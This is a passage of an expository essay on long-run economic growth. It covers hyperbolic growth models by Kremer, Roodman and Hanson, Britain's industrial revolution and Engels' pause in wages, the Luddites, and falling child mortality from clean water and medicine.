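A rising growth rate could have many causes, so Kremer also compared regions that had no contact with one another. When the ice melted around 10,000 BC, rising seas covered the land bridges between them. If each region began with similar technology and population density, the largest had the most inventors and should have advanced furthest by 1500.

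| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| Eurasia and Africa | 84 | 4.85 |
| The Americas | 38 | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018–0.074 |
| Flinders Island | about 0.0007 | 0 |

Kremer ranks the five regions' technology in the same order as their land area. The Americas had farming, cities and elaborate calendars. Mainland Australians lived by hunting and gathering, but had boomerangs and spear-throwers. Tasmanians had neither, and had even lost the ability to make bone tools. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island, near Tasmania, died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. If land area had nothing to do with technology, the chance of the two rankings matching would be 1 in 120.

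This test is useful because it depends much less on guesses about how ancient populations grew. But there are only five cases, and large continents have other advantages, such as more species of plants and animals to domesticate. The model also matches the ranking of the cases better than the size of the differences between them. When Kremer set it to reproduce the density of Eurasia and Africa, it gave the Americas 0.056 people per square kilometre, about a sixth of his estimate of the actual density. It also required a population effect about six times as strong as the one in his time series for the world.

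### Roodman's model of world output

Population is a poor guide to the size of the economy once incomes start to rise. At Open Philanthropy, David Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, therefore studied the value of everything the world produces. His preferred series runs from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC to $73.6 trillion in 2019, in 1990 dollars. In simplified form, his equation is

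growth rate of y = s y^B + δ + random shock

Here y is world output, s sets the pace, and δ allows for steady losses, such as worn-out tools and forgotten knowledge. B equals r − 1 in the basic growth equation, so growth is hyperbolic if B is above zero. Roodman's estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error (a measure of its likely inaccuracy) of 0.05. Leaving aside losses and shocks, each doubling of output raises the growth rate by 46 per cent.

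The random shocks are Roodman's main technical improvement on Kremer. A plague or an early invention changes the size of the economy, which changes its later growth, so the effects can build up for centuries. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) describes 20 simulated histories that start in 10,000 BC. Output became infinite before 3000 BC in one of them and was still finite in AD 5000 in others. In simulations that start from actual output in 2019, the median date when output becomes infinite is 2047, with a standard error of eight years. The calculated chance that it never does is about 1 in 10^69.

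That implausibly small number depends on the equation being right, and Roodman's own checks show that the equation is at least incomplete. When he fitted the model only to data up to 1700, output in 1820 was higher than in about 95 per cent of the simulated histories. Output was also unusually high in 1870 and 1913, and growth since 1990 has been slower than the model predicts. The date is also sensitive to recent data. The median was 2031 when the series ended in 2000, and adding 19 more years of data made it 16 years later.

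Roodman takes the 2047 result as a sign that an economy is unstable when its output increases all of its inputs and they in turn increase its output. He doesn't offer the date as a forecast, since infinite output is physically impossible. Suppose labour, equipment, skills and technology each start at 1 and produce an output of 1. In the first generation, people invest enough to raise each of them to 2. Doubling labour, equipment and skills together doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. If people invest the same share of this larger output, each input rises by 4, to 6, and output reaches 36, a ninefold increase after the first generation's fourfold one.

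The standard economic model of growth, which Robert Solow developed in the 1950s, avoids this explosion by assuming that technology and the workforce grow at fixed rates whatever happens to output. Roodman shows that if all inputs depend on output, steady growth is almost impossible under plausible assumptions, and the economy tends either to explode or to decay. When he added natural resources that production uses up, output in one simulation soared and then fell to almost nothing. The simulation is crude, since the people in it never change their behaviour as resources run out, but it shows that accelerating growth in the past is compatible with either a boom or a crash. Roodman thinks artificial intelligence is the most plausible route to another boom.

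### Guesses, jumps and separate eras

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel argues that hardly any of this evidence can show what growth was like before modern times. As far as he could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC ultimately come from a single speculative paragraph in a much older book. Roodman's output series has the same problem, because it combines largely the same population estimates with an assumed income of $400 per person in 10,000 BC.

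A modest error in the population estimate for AD 1 could account for most of the early acceleration. In Kremer's data, population grew by 0.037 per cent a year from 10,000 BC to AD 1 and by 0.073 per cent a year from then until 1600. If 255 million people were alive in AD 1 instead of 170 million, the two rates become 0.042 and 0.047 per cent. Such an error is quite possible, since a database that Roodman cites gives a margin of 75 per cent either way for that date. Roodman found that changing all his early figures in the same direction moved his median date only to 2043 or 2050. But changing them together leaves the pattern within the ancient period largely intact, so his test doesn't answer Garfinkel's objection.

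When Garfinkel fitted a similar equation to population before 1700, he got a range for B of roughly −0.2 to 0.5. This range includes zero, which would mean plain exponential growth, and excludes 1, the value in Kremer's simple model. Growth clearly sped up around the Industrial Revolution, but Garfinkel concludes that a one-off change fits the evidence at least as well as steady acceleration over ten thousand years. He finds a one-off change plausible because industrial economies differ from farming ones in many ways, including their fuels, schools, laws and organised research.

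Commenting on Garfinkel's essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano objected that growth also accelerated gradually after 1500, when the data are better. He added that a theory with several separate jumps can fit almost anything because it has more adjustable numbers. Garfinkel replied that a transition lasting a few centuries would look much the same, and that potatoes and maize from the Americas gave the Old World an unusual boost in this period. Roodman accepted that growth may come in jumps, but argued that the exact value of B matters less than whether it is above zero, since any positive value leads to infinity.

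Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) develops a version of the theory of jumps. In his preferred model, revised in 2000, growth is exponential within each era but far faster in each new one. The hunting economy doubled every 224,000 years, the farming economy doubled every 909 years, and the industrial economy would eventually double every 6.3 years. The average error was 1.7 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for the best hyperbola, though Hanson's model has more adjustable numbers. The model also implied that growth would soon speed up a lot, but world output took 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019.

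Hanson calculates that if the next jump resembles earlier ones, output will double about every two weeks, and that this could begin within a century. He bases the calculation on three past jumps, including one from the growth of animal brains to the growth of human economies, and three are too few to support such a precise figure. Roodman also objects that the model has no mechanism to explain why a new era begins when it does. Hanson suggests that some kinds of growth may be possible only once an economy is large enough, but he doesn't test this.

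The case is strong that growth has been self-reinforcing in the sense that a larger, more advanced world has grown faster than a small, primitive one. The case that one equation describes the whole period is much weaker, because the data from before 1500 are also consistent with a few large jumps. But a theory of jumps doesn't imply that the future is safe or predictable. Garfinkel himself thinks that two past jumps, taken alone, would suggest a better than even chance of at least one more.

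### Fewer births

The feedback between population and technology broke down in the twentieth century, and the full version of Kremer's model offers a possible explanation. Population can't adjust instantly because people can have and raise only so many children. Technology has no such limit in the model, and it improves faster as population grows. With α at 2/3, population must grow three times as fast as technology to keep income per person from rising. If technology improves by 1 per cent a year, income therefore rises unless population grows by 3 per cent a year, and world population has never grown that fast.

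As people get richer, they have more surviving children at first, but beyond some level of income they have fewer. Kremer lists several possible reasons. When wages are higher, parents give up more income to spend time on children, especially as women's earnings rise, and parents with more education tend to have smaller families. Roodman cites the economist Oded Galor, who emphasises that new technology increases the demand for skills, so parents have fewer children and spend more on educating each of them.

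The average number of children per woman fell from 4.97 at the birth rates of the early 1950s to 2.47 at those of 2015–20, according to UN figures in Roodman's paper. World population growth peaked at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968 and has since halved. In 1960, the scientist Heinz von Foerster and two students fitted a hyperbola to past population figures and calculated, perhaps as a joke, that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026), their formula gave more than 25 billion people by 2020, about three times the actual number.

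The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* estimated an 80 per cent chance that world population will peak this century, up from about 30 per cent a decade earlier. IISD reports that its central projection is a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. According to Aris (2026), in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick expect the peak much sooner, in 2056. They estimate that births worldwide have already fallen below the level needed to keep the population constant in the long run.

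In this account, people still produce new technology, but better technology no longer makes the population grow. If φ is below 1, as Jones thinks, technology's long-run growth rate is n/(1−φ), where n is the growth rate of population. With φ at 0.5, population growth of 1 per cent a year supports technological growth of 2 per cent a year, and if the population is constant, technological growth eventually falls to zero. Moving a larger share of people into research could sustain growth for a while, and AI might do the work of some of the missing researchers. Otherwise, the fall in birth rates that helped to raise incomes could eventually slow the growth of knowledge.

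### More people at the same standard of living

As long as technological growth sustained itself by increasing the population, it did little for the average person. Between 10,000 BC and 1500, population rose about a hundredfold. In Kremer's simple model, technology must have improved nearly fivefold to support the larger population, while income per person didn't rise at all.

The available estimates are close to this. Roodman uses figures from the economic historian Angus Maddison, who put average income at $467 a year in AD 1, $453 in 1000 and $566 in 1500. Income rose by about a fifth in those 1,500 years, while population multiplied by two and a half. By 2019, average income was roughly $9,500. The ancient figures are weak evidence, because scholars often had to assume that people lived near subsistence to estimate their incomes. But the skeletons Karnofsky considered also show no clear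 gain in height before 1700.

Income per person can even rise because of a disaster that makes life worse. The Black Death killed about a third of Europe's people in the fourteenth century, and historians think that the survivors' average income rose. In Kremer's model, with α at 2/3, losing a third of the population raises income per person by about 14 per cent until the population recovers.

A hundredfold increase in population is an enormous gain if each additional life worth living makes the world better, but not if all that matters is how well people live. The income at which population stops growing can be above the bare minimum for survival, because it depends on birth and death rates. In a Malthusian economy, a custom of marrying later could therefore raise living standards permanently, while a better plough could raise them only until the population caught up.

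## Britain's industrial revolution: output, wages and health

Malthus published his essay just as Britain was starting to escape the trap it described. British industry was turning to coal in place of wood, animals and human muscle, all of which require land for growing trees or food. By 1900, British workers were much better paid than their great-grandparents had been. But for several decades in between, output per worker rose while average wages hardly moved, and people in the new industrial towns died young.

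### Coal, steam and iron

Deep mines flood unless someone keeps pumping them. In 1712 Thomas Newcomen built a coal-burning steam engine that could do the pumping. It wasted most of the heat, but this hardly mattered at a colliery, where poor-quality coal cost almost nothing. With the pumps running, miners could reach deeper seams and sell more coal.

Some of this coal went to ironmakers. They had smelted iron with charcoal, so the supply of wood limited how much they could make. Abraham Darby then succeeded in smelting with coke, which is made by baking coal. Better ironworking then improved the engines. James Watt's more efficient design needed a cylinder bored so accurately that little steam leaked past the piston. The ironmaster John Wilkinson built a machine that could bore one, and in 1776 one of Watt's first engines began blowing air into Wilkinson's furnace.

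Railways became part of this self-reinforcing loop. Collieries already moved coal in horse-drawn wagons on rails, and engineers developed many of the early locomotives to replace the horses. Locomotives and rails required iron, ironmaking required coal, and cheaper transport allowed more distant customers to buy coal.

*When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) reproduces the historian E. A. Wrigley's estimates of energy use in England and Wales. The figures below are in petajoules. One petajoule is roughly the heat from burning 35,000 tonnes of coal.

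| Year | Coal | All other sources | Growth in coal use per year until the next date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1560 | 6.9 | 58.2 | 1.8% |
| 1700 | 84.0 | 84.9 | 1.0% |
| 1750 | 140.8 | 90.1 | 2.2% |
| 1800 | 408.7 | 108.4 | 2.9% |
| 1850 | 1,689.1 | 146.2 | |

In 1850 coal supplied about 75 times as much energy as firewood had in 1750. England could not have grown that much wood. The growth rate of coal use also rose after 1750, as it would if the feedback were strong enough for hyperbolic growth. But three intervals are too few to establish hyperbolic growth, and coal use had grown faster between 1560 and 1700 than between 1700 and 1750. The growth before 1700 came before steam engines, when people burned coal mainly to heat homes and in trades such as boiling salt, so the loop sped up a coal trade that was already large.

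The loop was also small compared with the whole economy. Allen (2009) argues in *Engels' pause* that the new industries became large enough to affect national growth only after 1800. People in most other trades still worked much as their parents had.

### Productivity growth from about 1600

Bouscasse and colleagues estimate productivity from wages and population, which are among the best recorded figures for early England. Like Kremer, they treat the amount of land as fixed. In simplified form, their equation is

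W = (1 − θ) A (Z/L)^θ

W is the real wage, A is productivity, Z is land, L is the number of workers, and θ is the percentage by which output rises when land increases by one per cent. If A stays the same, wages and population move in opposite directions along a fixed curve. If wages and population both rise, productivity must have risen.

England stayed close to one such curve for more than three centuries. Plague halved the population between 1300 and 1450, and wages rose. As the population recovered, wages fell, and by 1630 both were almost back to their 1300 levels. But during the seventeenth century wages began to rise above the curve. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that productivity didn't grow before 1600, then grew by about 2 per cent a decade until 1800 and by 5 per cent a decade between 1810 and 1860.

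At these rates, productivity rose by about half in the two centuries before 1800 and by a little over a quarter between 1800 and 1850. Growth therefore began long before the factories. It also began before the Civil War and the revolution of 1688, which some historians credit with starting it by limiting the Crown's power. Bouscasse and colleagues suggest looking at earlier changes, such as printing, wider literacy, the decline of feudalism and overseas trade. Clark also compared wages with population in *The Condition of the Working Class in England, 1209-2004* (2005), and dated the break to about 1640.

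The date of 1600 is more certain than the size of the later acceleration. The researchers estimated the first turning point from the data, considering dates between 1550 and 1800, but fixed the second at 1810. The likely range for growth is 1 to 4 per cent a decade in the earlier period and 3 to 8 per cent in the later one, so the ranges overlap.

The later figure also depends on how Bouscasse and colleagues treat coal. Steam power made production less dependent on land, and their estimate of θ fell from 0.54 before 1760 to 0.29 in 1860. They count this as a change in the structure of the economy, not as productivity growth. When they held θ constant, productivity growth after 1800 was 16 per cent a decade. Most people would call steam power a technical advance, so the lower figure understates technology's contribution. In other ways the measure overstates it, because it includes everything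 that raised output from given land, labour and capital, and they list colonial exploitation as one example.

### Three views of the real wage

Historians have argued for generations over whether early industrial workers shared in this growth. Econlib's *Industrial Revolution and the Standard of Living* traces the modern debate to a 1949 paper by T. S. Ashton, who concluded that real wages rose after 1820. The Marxist historian Eric Hobsbawm later disputed this conclusion. Much of the disagreement since then has been about the prices used to convert money wages into real wages.

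Feinstein (1998), in *Pessimism Perpetuated*, made new estimates of earnings and living costs from 1770 to 1870, then adjusted for unemployment, the number of dependants each worker supported and the costs of living in towns. He concluded that the average working-class family's living standards rose by less than 15 per cent between the 1780s and the 1850s. Clark's estimates, based on building workers' wages, are more optimistic. They show no trend in real wages before 1800 and a sharp rise afterwards. He has also argued that manual workers' real incomes grew much more than output per person during the industrial revolution, so workers gained more than employers.

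| Series | Workers covered | Change in real wages or living standards |
|---|---|---|
| Feinstein | Male and female manual workers, with adjustments for family circumstances | Up by less than 15% from the 1780s to the 1850s |
| Allen, using Feinstein's wage index | Manual workers | Up 12% from 1780 to 1840, then 123% from 1840 to 1900 |
| Clark | Building workers | No trend before 1800, then a sharp rise |

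Allen had already built a price index from what he considered the best parts of Feinstein's and Clark's. According to *Pessimism Preserved* (2007), the index gave wage growth close to Feinstein's. Allen adds that even Clark's series contains a pause, though a milder one.

Mokyr (1988), in *Is There Still Life in the Pessimist Case?*, estimated living standards from consumption instead of wages. He measured how consumption of certain goods rose with living standards between 1855 and 1900, then applied this relationship to consumption between 1790 and 1850. He found no reason to reject the view that living standards had improved little or not at all in the earlier period. The method assumes that tastes and the relative prices of the goods did not change much, but its errors differ from those of a wage index, so its agreement with Feinstein is useful evidence. The pessimists have the better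 case for the period before about 1840. By about 1870 every series is rising, and there is little left to dispute.

### Engels' pause

In *The Condition of the Working Class in England* (1845), the German socialist Friedrich Engels described a country where industrialists grew rich while workers stayed poor. Allen named the pause in wage growth after Engels. The table gives Allen's estimates of annual growth.

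| Period | Output per worker | Real wage |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26% | 0.39% |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63% | 0.00% |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12% | 0.86% |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03% | 1.61% |

Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46 per cent and the real wage by 12 per cent. Much of the difference went to the owners of businesses, buildings and machines. Their share of national income rose from about 20 per cent in the late eighteenth century to over 40 per cent by the middle of the nineteenth, while labour's share fell from about 60 per cent to around half. The yearly return on capital rose from about 10 per cent to over 20 per cent.

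Allen's explanation is that new technology made capital scarce. Employers in early industrial Britain could seldom replace workers with machines or machines with workers. A new mill needed both, and its workers needed houses and streets. Allen estimates the elasticity of substitution at about 0.2, so when labour became 10 per cent more expensive relative to capital, employers raised the ratio of capital to labour by only about 2 per cent. As a result, when inventions let each worker produce more, there was too little capital to match, and its owners could charge more for it.

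Household budgets from the period suggest that workers on average saved nothing, so the money for new capital came from landlords and capitalists. Allen estimates investment as a share of national income as

I/Y = 0.138 × (share of rent) + 0.196 × (share of profit)

With rent and profit each at 20 per cent of income, the investment rate is 6.7 per cent. With rent at 10 per cent and profit at 40, it is 9.2 per cent. Inequality thus financed faster investment, and by the middle of the nineteenth century Britain had enough capital to use the new technology. After that, wages could rise with productivity. Profit and investment at first reinforced each other, and this positive feedback gave way to negative feedback as capital became less scarce.

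Allen tested the explanation by changing one cause at a time in a mathematical model of the economy. When he held productivity growth at its pre-industrial rate, the economy did not grow and inequality did not rise. When he removed population growth, wages kept up with output almost from the start, because there were fewer new workers to house and equip. But population growth alone cannot explain the pause in wage growth, since the population grew just as fast after 1860, when wages were rising quickly.

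Bouscasse and colleagues argue that rapid population growth was the main force that held wages down, because land still mattered a great deal. Allen instead emphasises the flow of income to capital, an idea that now features in debates about automation and AI. The estimates by Bouscasse and colleagues also suggest an answer to Allen's point about the years after 1860. With returns on capital unchanged, a 10 per cent rise in population would have lowered wages by about 6.5 per cent before 1760 but only by about 4 per cent in 1860, because land had become less important in an economy that ran on coal.

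In *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution*, Crafts (2022) disputes the shift towards profits. He agrees that output per worker grew faster than what wages could buy, but finds that labour's share of income changed little. Both can be true if the goods workers made became cheaper relative to the goods they bought. Suppose a weaver's daily wage buys either ten yards of cloth or ten loaves of bread. A new machine doubles her output, and the price of cloth halves. Her wage now buys twenty yards, so it has kept up with productivity when measured in cloth, and her employer's share of the revenue is unchanged. But her wage still buys only ten loaves, and she probably spends much more on bread than on cloth. The gain goes to people who buy cloth, including customers abroad.

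Allen anticipated part of this objection. He recalculated the shares in the money values of the time and still found that labour's share fell, from 50 per cent in 1801 to 45 per cent in 1841, though by less than in his main figures. He also calculated profits by subtracting estimated wages and rents from estimated output, so an error in any of the three changes the profit share. It is more certain that wages lagged behind output than who received the difference.

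### Shorter people and longer working years

Some of the evidence on heights and death rates gives a worse picture of living standards than wages do. In *Height, Health and History* (1990), Roderick Floud, Kenneth Wachter and Annabel Gregory found that the average height of military recruits fell among men born in the second quarter of the nineteenth century, though wages started to rise during those years. But recruits were not a random sample. If better civilian jobs drew away the taller and healthier men, the average height of recruits would have fallen without any change in the population.

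Poor health is probably part of the explanation, given the death rates. Simon Szreter and Graham Mooney estimated in 1998 that life expectancy in the large industrial cities fell sharply in the 1830s. Wages in these cities were often higher than in the countryside, but a family couldn't use a pay rise to buy a sewer or clean water for its street. According to Allen, Britain built its new towns as cheaply as possible because capital was scarce. The shortage that held down wages therefore made the towns unhealthy too. Feinstein deducted the costs of urban life from wages, but such a deduction can't account for a loss like the death of a child.

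People may also have worked more. The economic historians Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf estimate that the number of days worked per year kept rising after the early seventeenth century, to far above its medieval level. Other researchers have found much smaller changes. If annual income rises by 12 per cent while the number of working days rises by 10 per cent, pay per day rises by less than 2 per cent, and the worker has less free time. Allen did not adjust his figures for longer working years, so some of the productivity growth they show may come from people working more.

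Children had always worked on farms and in cottage trades, but cotton mills and mines employed them for long shifts under overseers and at the pace of machines. Their wages counted towards family income, so a family could look better off when an eight-year-old went to work in a mill, even though the child lost health, schooling and play. In 1833 Parliament banned most textile mills from employing children under nine, and in 1842 it banned all women and girls, and boys under ten, from working underground in mines. These laws reduced some families' earnings but almost certainly improved the children's lives.

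### Spinners, weavers and Luddites

National averages can also hide the losses of people whose trades disappeared. Suppose all workers earn the same at first, then 5 per cent lose half their pay and the rest gain 10 per cent. The average wage still rises by 7 per cent.

Spinning was the first large trade to suffer. Women and children across the countryside had spun wool, flax and cotton by hand, often to supplement a farm labourer's wage. A weaver used yarn much faster than one spinner could make it, so spinning employed a great many people. From the 1760s, inventors developed machines that let one person spin many threads at once, and factories soon supplied cotton yarn far more cheaply than women could spin it at home. Hand spinning of wool declined later. Many of the women had small children and lived far from a mill, so the new factory jobs were of little use to them. Their earnings had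 been small and irregular, and wage series based on men's full-time jobs leave out almost all of this loss.

Handloom weavers at first benefited from the same machines. Cheap yarn made cloth cheaper, so people bought more of it, and there was not yet a good machine for weaving. In the late eighteenth century, weavers were in great demand and many earned well. This attracted newcomers, who could learn to weave plain cotton fairly quickly. Merchants paid by the piece, and they cut their rates as the number of weavers grew.

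Competition among handloom weavers had lowered their earnings before the power loom became common in the 1820s and 1830s. A weaver whose rate fell by half had to weave twice as much cloth to earn the same, and the extra cloth pushed prices down further. Weavers stayed in the trade for decades after it stopped paying a decent living. Older men had few alternatives, and many disliked the factory's fixed hours and supervision. The trade shrank mostly because older weavers died and young people chose other work.

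The demands of the Luddites, who broke machines between 1811 and 1816, were mostly about pay and the rules of their trades, although their name now suggests hatred of technology. Framework knitters in the Midlands had used knitting frames for generations, but they objected to employers who cut rates, hired people who had not served an apprenticeship, or used wide frames to make cheap stockings that fell apart. In Yorkshire, skilled cloth finishers opposed machines that replaced them, and had first asked Parliament to enforce old laws restricting such machinery. Parliament had refused Lancashire weavers' petition for a minimum wage. In 1812 it made frame-breaking punishable by death, and the courts hanged a number of Luddites.

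Destroying machines could not have protected these trades for long, because manufacturers elsewhere would have kept using machines. But the Luddites were right that machinery threatened their own livelihoods. Although it benefited the country, as they had been told it would, it did not help a forty-year-old cloth finisher with no other skill.

### Why wages eventually rose

In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that higher productivity does not automatically raise wages. A machine that only replaces workers can reduce the demand for them. Wages rise if workers have enough power to claim part of the gain and either the technology also creates new tasks for people or other industries expand and hire. In their account, early textile machinery mainly replaced workers, at a time when few of them could vote and the law obstructed unions. Railways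 and later industries needed drivers, clerks, mechanics and engineers. Unions and a wider electorate then helped workers win better pay and conditions.

The timing of events partly tests the two explanations. In Allen's series, real wages grew by 0.86 per cent a year between 1830 and 1860, before many working men gained the vote in 1867 and 1884 and before unions gained secure legal status in the 1870s. These changes therefore can't explain why wages began to rise. But between 1860 and 1900, wages grew faster than output per worker, and labour's share of income returned to about its late eighteenth-century level. Stronger unions and the wider franchise may well have contributed to that.

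Allen's model cannot rule out a role for bargaining power, because it assumes that competition sets wages. It reproduces the timing of the pause in wage growth well, even though Allen set it up using income shares from only 1770 and 1860. He attributes its larger errors after 1860 to freer trade, foreign investment and emigration. Cheap American grain also lowered food prices, though he thinks this mattered less than capital and productivity. The causes are hard to separate. Railways, for example, were one of the century's largest investments, as Allen's theory requires, and they also created many new kinds of jobs, as Acemoglu and Johnson's requires.

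The two accounts are more compatible than their different emphases suggest. More capital and new tasks allowed employers to pay higher wages, and in most trades competition for workers probably did more than unions to start the rise. Political power mattered more for things that no individual worker could negotiate, such as limits on child labour, shorter factory hours and sewers. Sanitation improved lives independently of wages, and it came late partly because the property owners who dominated local elections did not want to pay for it.

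### The cost of a delay

In Allen's figures, output per worker and real wages both nearly tripled between 1760 and 1900, so workers as a class had caught up by the end. Someone who judges only by the final result could therefore ignore the earlier pause in wage growth. But a weaver who was twenty in 1810 was fifty in 1840 and did not benefit from his grandchildren's higher wages, so the claim that technology improved life was false for people like him.

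A fair judgement also depends on what would have happened without industry. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that doubling the population, with no improvement in productivity and no new source of energy, would have cut wages by almost 40 per cent. Britain's population more than doubled between 1760 and 1840, yet average wages rose slightly. If the population would have grown as fast anyway, the average worker was already much better off than they would have been without the new technology. If industry caused much of that growth, by encouraging people to marry earlier, the benefit was smaller. In either case, these are averages, and they don't show that the spinners and weavers benefited.

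British wage figures also leave out people abroad. By the middle of the nineteenth century, enslaved people in the American South grew most of the cotton used in British mills. Demand from the mills helped make slavery there more profitable and encouraged its expansion. In India, spinners and weavers lost customers to cheap British cloth. These people were among those harmed most by Britain's industrialization, and most of them did not live to share the gains.

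The delay matters most where someone could have shortened it. Allen argues that wages could not have kept pace with productivity, because income had to shift to property owners before the country could save enough. But his model has no government that could tax rents and profits to build drains and houses or pay pensions to displaced weavers. Such a tax might have slowed private investment a little. By 1840 output per worker was 46 per cent higher than in 1780, so the country could have afforded some compensation for the minority whose trades had disappeared, but Parliament chose to offer them very little.

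## Sanitation, medicine and household machines: longer lives and the dispute over happiness

British towns, where living conditions had shortened people's lives, became healthier in the later nineteenth century as councils built sewers and piped in clean water. In the twentieth century, child deaths fell in every country in the world. This fall is the best evidence that growing knowledge improves life, since people who disagree about cars and factories generally agree that it is better for a child to live. Electricity and household machines spread in the same period but saved less time than one might expect. In surveys, people in some rich countries rate their lives no higher than their grandparents did.

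### The fall in child deaths

In almost every past society that researchers have studied, about half of all children died before adulthood. Our World in Data's *Mortality in the past* (2019) collects estimates from places including ancient Peru, Iron Age Mallorca and imperial China. The true figures may be higher, because small bones decay quickly and many registers left out babies who died soon after birth. In Sweden, which has kept national statistics since 1749, 40 per cent of children between 1750 and 1780 died before the age of 15. Worldwide, the share was still about a quarter in 1950 and is now about 4 per cent.

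The table compares the world with Sweden, now one of the richest countries, and India, which is still fairly poor.

| Place | Deaths before age five per 1,000 births | Life expectancy at birth (years) |
|---|---|---|
| World | more than 400 in 1800, 37 in 2023 | under 30 in 1800, 73 in 2023 |
| Sweden | 381 in 1800, 2 in 2022 | 52 in the 1890s, 83 in 2021 |
| India | about 250 in 1950, 27 in 2024 | about 25 in 1800, 72 in 2023 |

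The global child death rates come from Our World in Data and from *Levels & Trends in Child Mortality* (2025) by UN IGME, a United Nations group of statisticians. The Swedish figures come from Statista's *Child mortality rate (under five years old) in Sweden*, Project Runeberg's *Sweden* (a 1914 handbook) and Health Systems Facts. For India, the child death figures come from Our World in Data's *How child mortality has declined in the last two centuries* (2018) and Vajiram & Ravi's *UNIGME Report 2025, Key Findings, India's Performance*, and the life expectancy figures come from Roser's *Life expectancy increased in all countries of the world* (2015) and the UN's population estimates. The figures for 1800 are rough because researchers often had to calculate early rates from infant deaths or life expectancy, as Our World in Data's *Child mortality rate* explains.

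Adults live longer too. According to Our World in Data's *Life expectancy*, death rates fell at all ages, though famine in China, AIDS in Africa and the COVID-19 pandemic caused large temporary reversals. The gains also reached poor countries quickly. Our World in Data's *Twice as long* reports that life expectancy in 1950 was 72 years in Norway, the highest in the world, and 26 in Mali. By 2019, the world average was slightly higher than Norway's had been in 1950.

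Progress has since slowed. The death rate among children under five fell by 3.9 per cent a year between 2000 and 2015 but by only 1.5 per cent a year between 2015 and 2024, according to UNICEF's *Levels & Trends in Child Mortality* (2026). If the faster decline had continued, the rate in 2024 would have been about a fifth lower, and nearly a million fewer children would have died that year. Instead, 4.9 million died, and WHO's *Progress in reducing child deaths slows as 4.9 million children die* (2026) attributes most of these deaths to causes that cheap, proven measures can prevent. A child in the country with the highest death rate is 57 times as likely to die before five as one in the country with the lowest.

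### From surviving children to more research

Better health can lead to more knowledge, which can improve health further. Children who are rarely ill learn more at school, and some of them become doctors, chemists or engineers. A more productive workforce can pay for more laboratories, whose discoveries save more children. Lower child mortality may also have contributed to the fall in birth rates and the rise in schooling.

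There is good evidence that health improves schooling. Around 1910, about 40 per cent of school-age children in the American South had hookworm, an intestinal parasite that causes anaemia and tiredness. A charity funded by John D. Rockefeller then paid for treatment across the region. The economist Hoyt Bleakley found in 2007 that school attendance and literacy rose most where infection had been most common, and that children there later earned more as adults.

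The effect on national income is less certain. In *Disease and Development* (2007), Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson studied the spread of penicillin, vaccines and the insecticide DDT from the 1940s. Countries that had suffered most from the diseases these could control gained the most in life expectancy. As Malthus would have expected, their populations grew faster as a result, but their income per person did not, at least over the next 40 years. The economists David Bloom, David Canning and Günther Fink object that these countries were less healthy in 1940, which may itself have slowed their later economic growth. If they are right, the comparison understates the economic benefit of better health.

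This feedback loop also has a limit. When the share of children who reach 15 rises from 50 to 96 per cent, the same number of births produces almost twice as many potential researchers. Saving all the remaining children would add only another 4 per cent. More schooling can extend the loop, but slowly, since a baby saved by a vaccine today will not publish research for about 25 years. Better health has probably helped knowledge to grow, but there is no sign that it makes growth hyperbolic.

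### Longer lives at the same income

Before people understood infection, even the rich could do little to avoid it. *The evolution of health inequalities in the western world* (Lahelma, 2026) describes an argument that health differed little between rich and poor Europeans until about the middle of the seventeenth century. There were exceptions, such as early seventeenth-century Geneva, where life expectancy at birth was 37 years for women in the highest occupational class and only 21 for women in the lowest. From the middle of the eighteenth century, life expectancy began to rise in much of Europe, and it rose faster among the upper classes. Better knowledge and living conditions therefore first benefited people who could already afford good food and housing.

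Samuel Preston tried to separate the effect of knowledge from that of income in *The Changing Relation between Mortality and Level of Economic Development* (1975). He plotted countries' life expectancy against their income per person in the 1900s, the 1930s and the 1960s. In each period, the points lay close to a curve that rose steeply among poor countries and flattened out among rich ones. But the curve moved upwards over time, so a country in the 1960s had a higher life expectancy than a country with the same real income in the 1930s.

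Preston then calculated how much life expectancy would have risen if the curve had stayed where it was in the 1930s and countries had only become richer. Income growth explained 10 to 25 per cent of the actual rise by the 1960s, and the rest came from the upward movement of the curve. Costa Ricans now live slightly longer than Americans on about a third of the income, so a country can still have good health without great wealth.

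The upward movement reflects more than medical knowledge. Governments ran vaccination campaigns and sprayed against mosquitoes, partly with money from foreign donors, and more mothers learned to read. In a later study of poor countries, Preston found that income, literacy and food supply together explained about half of the gain in life expectancy between 1940 and 1970. A poor country can also use a vaccine that richer countries paid to develop. Preston's results therefore show that a country can become healthy without getting rich first, but not that the world could have made the same discoveries without economic growth.

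### Clean water in American cities

Clean water is a plausible cause of the early decline in deaths, since sewage in drinking water spreads typhoid, cholera and other diseases. In the early twentieth century, American cities began to filter their water through sand and add chlorine to kill bacteria. Because cities started at different times, David Cutler and Grant Miller could estimate the effect in *The Role of Public Health Improvements in Health Advances* (2005). They used death rates from 13 cities between 1900 and 1936 and compared how the rates changed before and after each city started treating its water.

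They concluded that clean water caused nearly half of the fall in total mortality in these cities and three-quarters of the fall in infant mortality. They also estimated that the benefits were worth more than 23 times the cost. This became one of the most famous results in public health history. The effect on mortality was surprisingly large because typhoid, the disease most closely linked to dirty water, caused only a few per cent of all deaths. For the estimate to be right, clean water must also have prevented many deaths from other diseases, perhaps because people weakened by one infection die more easily from the next.

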